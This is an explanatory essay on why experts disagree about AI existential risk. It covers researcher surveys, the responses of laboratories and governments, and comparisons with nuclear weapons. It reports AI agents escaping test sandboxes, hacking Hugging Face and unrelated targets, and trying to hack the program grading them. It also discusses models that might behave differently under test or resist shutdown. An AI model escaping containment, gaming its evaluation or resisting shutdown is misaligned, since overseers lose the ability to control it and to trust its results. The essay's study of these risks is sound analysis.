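*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tried to explain why estimates of P(doom) range from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to learn them.

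Two surveys from 2026 mainly concern AI's progress and effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and members of the public. The panel forecast AI's overall impact on society, the arrival of artificial general intelligence and near-term progress on a benchmark. The institute also repeated a question from the panel's first round, in summer 2025, to see whether the answers had changed.

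*The AI expectations gap*, an Anthropic study by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), compared the company's staff with American adults. It surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The key findings cover capabilities, productivity and jobs, not catastrophe. The staff all work for one company, and not all are researchers. The survey is evidence that people at a leading laboratory expect rapid progress, but it does not show whether they fear it.

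### Which surveys can be compared

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | 67 computer scientists | Not reported | Risk of a machine takeover | About half said "negligible" |
| 2016, Etzioni | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | Date of superintelligence | 67.5% said more than 25 years, 25% never |
| 2016, AI Impacts | 352 conference authors | 21% | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 5% |
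| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 conference authors | 17% | Same as 2016 | Median 5%, mean 14%; 48% gave at least 10% |
| 2022, Michael and colleagues | 327 language researchers | About 5% | Plausibility of a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | Same as 2016 | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of online papers | About 4% | Greatest single worry | 3.4% named existential risk |

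Only the three AI Impacts rows can properly be compared with one another. Even their populations differ, because the 2023 survey included more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that the added venues made no notable difference to opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a median of 2% for a similar question in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, but that survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

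The 1972 and 2023 results can be compared only loosely. In 2023, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. About half the field seems to have thought the danger more than negligible in both years, but Michie's respondents in 1972 chose between words, and nobody knows what percentage they would have called negligible. They were also asked about a takeover, which is not the same as an extremely bad outcome.

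AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for human researchers.

### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried. A survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk shows how large this effect can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer to a question about extinction was 50.5% before the event began. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% on almost the same question. Most of the gap probably arose because the audience had chosen to attend.

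AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think that self-selection affected its own results much less. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The median answer to those questions was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so people already worried about AI cannot account for it. But the figure looks less like an expert judgement if people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else.

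Non-response is a bigger problem in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. They report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited.

The wording of the questions also matters. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts replies that people had often claimed nobody in the field was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. The reply is sound, but it supports only the conclusion that concern was widespread, not that 5% is a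 reliable estimate of the risk.

The answers were inconsistent, which is a reason to treat them with caution. Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5%. Similarly, the 2023 forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation.

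In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when they were shown the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering. AI Impacts doubts that researchers who write 5% mean a probability that small, since they could have written 0% or 1%. That is probably right, but researchers may still write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I would not rule it out".

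Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not proven forecasters. The surveyed researchers' combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so neither date deserves much confidence. The shift does not show whether their estimates of danger are too high or too low.

The answers also leave unclear what respondents thought should be done about the risk. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress, and 27% said the current speed. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction and wants AI to advance faster may believe the benefits justify the risk, or may not have meant the 10% very seriously.

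## Whether the warnings changed what laboratories and governments did

From 2023 on, two of the most honoured researchers in AI joined those giving warnings, and the heads of the leading companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Governments held summits and passed laws. But the first clear pauses in training powerful systems came only in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI announced them after its AI systems had escaped from tests.

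### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton developed some of the main methods behind modern neural networks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He left Google in late April 2023, and Cade Metz of The New York Times broke the news on 1 May. Hinton said he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, not to criticise Google, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*.

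Hinton's age was part of the reason, but he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, Sara Brown of MIT's management school reported. He used to think that machines smarter than people were at least thirty to fifty years away. He now suspected that computers had a better way of learning than brains do. A thousand copies of one network can each study different material and then combine what they learn by sharing the strengths of their connections, while people have to explain things to one another in words. Good had made a similar point about linked machines in 1962, but Hinton could point to working systems.

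Hinton compared his own conduct with that of the scientists who built the bomb. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it. Hinton told The New York Times that he no longer gave that answer. Like Wiener in 1947, he compared the duties of scientists and did not say which invention was worse. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

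Geoffrey Hinton wanted researchers to slow down until they understood the risks better, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). His departure from Google is strong evidence of what he believed, because he was casting doubt on his life's work. But he left near the end of his career, when others could carry on without him, so his departure did little to slow AI research.

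Bengio changed what he worked on. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it might take only years or a couple of decades. He later led an international scientific report on AI safety backed by thirty countries. In 2025 he founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. McCarthy had described to Michie a similar machine in 1972.

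LeCun knew the same research as well as either of them and did not change his mind. The two conversions made it much harder to claim that only outsiders were worried, but they did not settle who was right.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bill Gates signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

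The 2023 Statement on AI Risk puts AI in the same class of priority as nuclear war, though someone who thought nuclear war far more likely could still have signed it. It goes further than the 2015 open letter, which did not mention extinction. The statement is good evidence that the people running three of the leading laboratories thought the danger real enough to sign, but it did not commit them to any action.

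Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had gone further, calling on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of the three laboratories did not, and no leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company less than four months after the letter.

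In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published eight days before the statement, founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that governments eventually create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, for the most powerful AI projects. They wanted "strong public oversight" of such systems but wrote that they did not yet know how to design it. They would have exempted less capable systems from licences and audits, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. The headline refers to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, which fits a proposal to inspect an industry that the founders wanted to keep.

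### What the companies promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Judged by the resources it committed, OpenAI took the warnings about such systems seriously in July 2023 but much less so by the following spring.

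Safety frameworks were a more lasting response. These are companies' published plans for handling dangerous abilities in their frontier models, the most capable models of the time. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The company names an ability that would worry it, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has that ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further.

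Frameworks of this kind are a reasonable answer to McCarthy's case for waiting. They demand little while models are harmless, and they oblige someone to watch for when models stop being harmless, which Michie's own standard for a pause also required. But each company chooses its thresholds, tests its own models and can rewrite its framework. Two companies have loosened their commitments for situations in which keeping them would hurt the company. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind.

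### Summits, institutes and laws

Governments acted faster than they had after any earlier warning. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing, Good and Michie had worked during the Second World War.

| Date | Step | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order | Developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests to the government | Binding until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
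| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation in studying risks, including "catastrophic" harm | None |
| November 2023 | British and American AI safety institutes | Government specialists test frontier models | Companies take part voluntarily |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments by 16 companies | Publish a safety framework, and hold back any model whose risks cannot be kept within its limits | None |
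| August 2024 | EU AI Act comes into force | From August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | From January 2026, large developers publish a framework, report critical incidents and protect whistle-blowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

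Judged by their funding, the AI safety institutes were a serious response to the warnings. Britain set aside £100 million in April 2023 for the task force that became its institute, compared with the £4,000 that Michie failed to get in 1973. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

The two laws matter most because the companies cannot withdraw from them. Both cover the danger that Wiener and Good described. A code of practice that helps companies comply with the European law lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. That threshold is far below the harm a nuclear war would do, which makes the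 law easier to apply, but it is little evidence of whether legislators expect anything worse.

Neither law limits how capable a model may become or how fast. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree so slow that he needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years.

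### The escapes and the call to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei later said that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them.

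OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August. This was a change of course by the strictest standard, but it came after an accident, unlike the biologists' pause of 1974. It is hard to credit OpenAI's decision to sixty years of warnings, though they may have helped its managers see a computer break-in as a sign of something worse.

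On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Good had expected this process, known as recursive self-improvement, to lead to an intelligence explosion. Amodei also feared that within six to twelve months, agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack but more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

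He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and immediately committed Anthropic to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made agreement difficult. He wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones as well. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

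Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, studying the dangers of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is McCarthy's argument, except that Amodei thinks the waiting is over. It has some force, since today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. But Amodei also counted more time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down, and that would have been just as useful in 2023. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

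Musk, who had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014, endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Altman did too, and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms. Endorsing the proposal on social media required nothing further of them, but people could later check whether Altman kept his promise about evaluators.

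Others doubted that companies should be making these decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race could produce the worst outcomes and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Some critics go further and suspect a commercial motive. Amodei's plan gives governments a large role, so he and Karpf disagree more about who can be trusted to shape the rules than about whether there should be any.

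### From the United Nations to the White House

Later in September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The council had first met to discuss AI in July 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Three years later, the head of a leading AI company was still asking countries to agree on standards that such a body might enforce. Any of the council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto its binding decisions.

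In an interview on 25 September, Gates warned that people misusing AI could cause a disaster with a billion deaths, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026). In July 2023, a few weeks after signing the statement on extinction, he had called the risks of AI "real but manageable". A billion deaths is the scale of a very large nuclear war. But he was talking about people using AI as a weapon, not about machines taking control, and his statement was about how bad such a disaster could be, not how likely it is.

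That same week, OpenAI paused training for a second time. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company's agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, because its improvements after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

The American government responded on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that companies are to accept four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", in effect answering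 yes to Karpf's question. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

By Basu's account, The New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. In the leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic believed this, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

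In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's, but it still controlled much of what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

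### Proposals for limits

An agreement to slow down needs a way to measure progress. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better models. A model gives a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

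Companies would agree on a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, admitting that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing them anyway and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures.

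Two days later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Fredkin, by contrast, said that in the 1970s he could persuade nobody around him to worry. Both accounts are anecdotal, and Axios did not name the employees or say how many there were.

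Axios also reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea. In 1966, Cade had imagined governments giving up control in much the same way, though he did not look forward to it.

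On 30 November both companies made proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, but they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal is only a statement of belief because, as Constantin noted, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not.

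In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a federal law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and control the pace of the most advanced work generally. States would be free to set stricter rules. He still thought stopping was neither feasible nor desirable, because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that it could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe otherwise.

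Amodei rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, since people's actions could change the odds. That is surely right, but it does not show how much people can change them. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted this without arguing for it.

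Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity alone was a poor basis for a limit. It measures a model only after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to predict text. It doesn't measure what the model learns in a later stage, reinforcement learning, when it learns by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could therefore game the limit, or stay just below it and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

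Kaplan's objection is a good one. The exchange is the most practical result of the debate, because two rivals disclosed commercially useful information and argued in public about how to measure the danger they both said they feared.

### Whether any company has slowed down

OpenAI stopped part of its most advanced training twice. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, already had a section on resuming frontier training, so the second pause seems to have been short. The company said it had paused at "a real competitive cost".

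Anthropic has done more, though no accident of its own forced it to. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to at least January to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. It also moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its safety measures catch up.

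Amodei called the delay proactive, and no incident at Anthropic prompted it. But the Hugging Face attack was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so accidents played some part in this decision too. The pause in releases depends on better filters against misuse by customers, which are worth having but do nothing about a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory.

Six weeks is a long time in a race where Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two he thought would greatly reduce the risk. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that training would otherwise have begun in November. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes some of the figures they would need. It describes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI,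 how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

Two companies have slowed parts of their work by weeks, but the field as a whole has sped up. METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

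One of Anthropic's measures directly targets Good's intelligence explosion. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. If each generation takes six months to develop, the wait adds about 8% to that time. If AI cut development time to two weeks, the wait would halve the pace. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait, but the rule doesn't bind other companies, and Anthropic can drop it whenever it chooses.

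## Whether the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Many of the inspections, thresholds and speed limits proposed for AI have nuclear precedents. How well they would work depends on which features AI shares with nuclear weapons. Rivalry drives the development of both, and the worst harm they could do may be similar, but they differ greatly in how well people understand the danger and how easily anyone could inspect it. In 2022, a group of skilled forecasters judged nuclear weapons more likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI more likely to kill nearly everyone.

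### Harm, agency and usefulness

Nuclear weapons have plainly done more harm than AI so far. The two bombs of 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, and AI has done nothing on that scale. Gates described a disaster with a billion deaths, and Amodei described a hijacked internet, but both are forecasts.

People who argue that AI's worst case is at least as bad as that of nuclear weapons usually say that a machine cleverer than people could use any weapon people have, including nuclear ones. This holds if the machine gains control of those weapons. By the same reasoning, a mad president is at least as dangerous as his nuclear arsenal. In both cases, the argument doesn't help anyone estimate how likely the danger is.

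A better reason to fear AI more than nuclear weapons is that AI can act on its own. A warhead does nothing until somebody launches it, and it cannot copy itself or persuade its guards to release it. OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests without anyone telling them to. But nuclear danger has always come partly from the people and machines that control the warheads. In June 1980, a faulty chip and a set of checklists sent bomber crews to their aircraft, and that system was hard to stop too. What an AI system can do also depends on the access people give it, so the difference matters most where companies let agents run for long periods with little supervision.

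The ingredients also differ. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large plants to produce. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, but so far he has been wrong about the most capable AI. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, most of them from one manufacturer in Taiwan, and enough electricity for a city, in data centres large enough for outsiders to see. Training resembles uranium production in these ways, but anyone who steals the finished model can copy it and run it on far less equipment. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, whereas a bomb will always need at least a few kilograms of plutonium, or not much less.

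Nuclear weapons do little good except, perhaps, by deterring war, whereas AI helps people write software, study proteins and find security flaws before criminals do. As McCarthy would have said, restraint means giving up some of these benefits. AI's usefulness also makes restraint harder to define. Power stations normally use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs use about 90%, so an inspector can measure the difference. No similar measurement distinguishes a model that repairs a bank's software from one that breaks into it, because both tasks need the same skill. In this respect AI is more like nuclear technology as a whole, which includes reactors and medical isotopes, than like nuclear weapons.

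### The calculation of 1946

The bomb's designers could use calculations to assess one of their worst fears. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller calculated during the war that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air, and took the problem to Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos. If fusing nitrogen nuclei released enough energy to heat the air around them, the reaction could spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this.

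Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the best-known version of the calculation in August 1946. They compared how quickly fusing nitrogen would add energy to the hot air with how quickly the air would lose it. The air would lose energy mainly because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around them. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the fire must go out.

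Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction. Even then, the energy losses were always greater than the gains. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, to a factor of roughly two at more than a hundred billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius to such a temperature. No bomb then under consideration could come close to doing this, and in a larger ball a further effect would drain energy from the electrons even faster.

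In the abstract, which Inside Science quotes, they concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". But they ended the report less confidently, writing that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable. They also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. The following March, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many bombs it would take to pollute the air.

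The 1946 report came a year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, so it cannot have reassured anyone beforehand. The wartime calculations were probably similar, but Teller admitted in October 1945 that the first test had been the riskier one, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from what they knew. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory supported the earlier conclusion, finding that no bomb could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

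Physicists could still be badly wrong about a bomb. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test released about two and a half times the expected energy, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The ignition calculation was safer because it only had to set an upper limit, rather than predict an explosion precisely.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist at whose home the Future of Life Institute began, called on AI companies to make a similar calculation before releasing a superintelligent system, by estimating the "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that if several companies agreed on the Compton constant, this would create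 the political will for global safety rules. He estimated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

The Compton constant takes its name from a story that Compton approved the Trinity test after seeing the odds of igniting the atmosphere. The story is poorly supported. The Guardian puts the odds at slightly less than one in three million, citing an interview Compton gave in 1959. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which Tegmark and three students proposed the constant, puts them at less than three in 100,000, about ninety times higher, and calls the story apocryphal. The 1946 report on atmospheric ignition compares energy gained with energy lost and gives no probability.

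That difference is the main objection to Tegmark's proposal. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could assume the worst about every unknown quantity and still find that the reaction would die out, because the rest of their calculation used well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a trained network will behave. Assuming the worst about an AI system's aims and abilities leads straight to predicting a disaster, so it can't put an upper limit on the danger. A capable model, unlike nitrogen, may also behave differently when it is being tested. Bostrom argued that it might behave well until people can no longer switch it off.

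Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in games, and acknowledged that their settings were simplified. Such results can help researchers compare methods of supervision, but they cannot support a figure like 90% for a machine nobody has built. The same paper gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 20%.

A company that had to publish an estimate would also choose its own assumptions, and billions of dollars would depend on a low answer. But it would at least have to state those assumptions, and outsiders could challenge them. Regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous machines. American nuclear reactors, for example, must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. But engineers can estimate that chance from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

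Even a reliable constant would not be enough, because companies would build more than one such system. If each new system carried an independent 1% chance of permanent loss of control, the chance that people were still in control would fall below 50% with the 69th. The risk of igniting the atmosphere, by contrast, required only one decision, before the Trinity test, because a second bomb of the same kind would be no more likely to ignite it.

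### Paired estimates

Without a calculation, the only probabilities available are people's judgements. The most useful ones apply the same definition of catastrophe to both dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI that does not share human values and one in 1,000 from nuclear war.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the AI forecasts, and the institute reported the nuclear ones separately.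 The tournament figures below are median forecasts for 2100.

| Who | Outcome | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI risk relative to nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 100 times |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | About half |
| Experts | Catastrophe | 12% | 8% | 1.5 times |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | About 5 times |
| Experts | Extinction | 3% | 0.55% | About 5.5 times |

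The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of why. By that measure, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six.

The forecasters' reasons for the low nuclear figure were mostly geographical. A war between great powers would fall mainly on the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would aim missiles at isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, could reach such places, but the forecasters disagreed about how bad it would be. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global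 war would.

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a hostile AI might go after the people who survived the first disaster. The forecasters who worried most about AI thought it could kill people to avoid being switched off, or use up resources people needed to live. Others replied that a machine would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places. Ranking AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk therefore depends on assuming that AI could pursue a goal after the first disaster, which it could do only if it can act by itself.

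The experts ranked AI higher for both catastrophe and extinction, but their figures are harder to compare than the superforecasters'. The same 88 superforecasters judged both risks, whereas about 30 AI experts judged AI and 13 nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons. If the AI experts exaggerated the importance of their own subject more than the nuclear experts did, the ranking for catastrophe could be wrong. The nuclear estimate for catastrophe looks reliable, because experts from other fields also put the chance at 8%. They put the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.19%, which would widen AI's lead for extinction.

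The AI half of the comparison is more doubtful. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so it did little to bring the two sides together.

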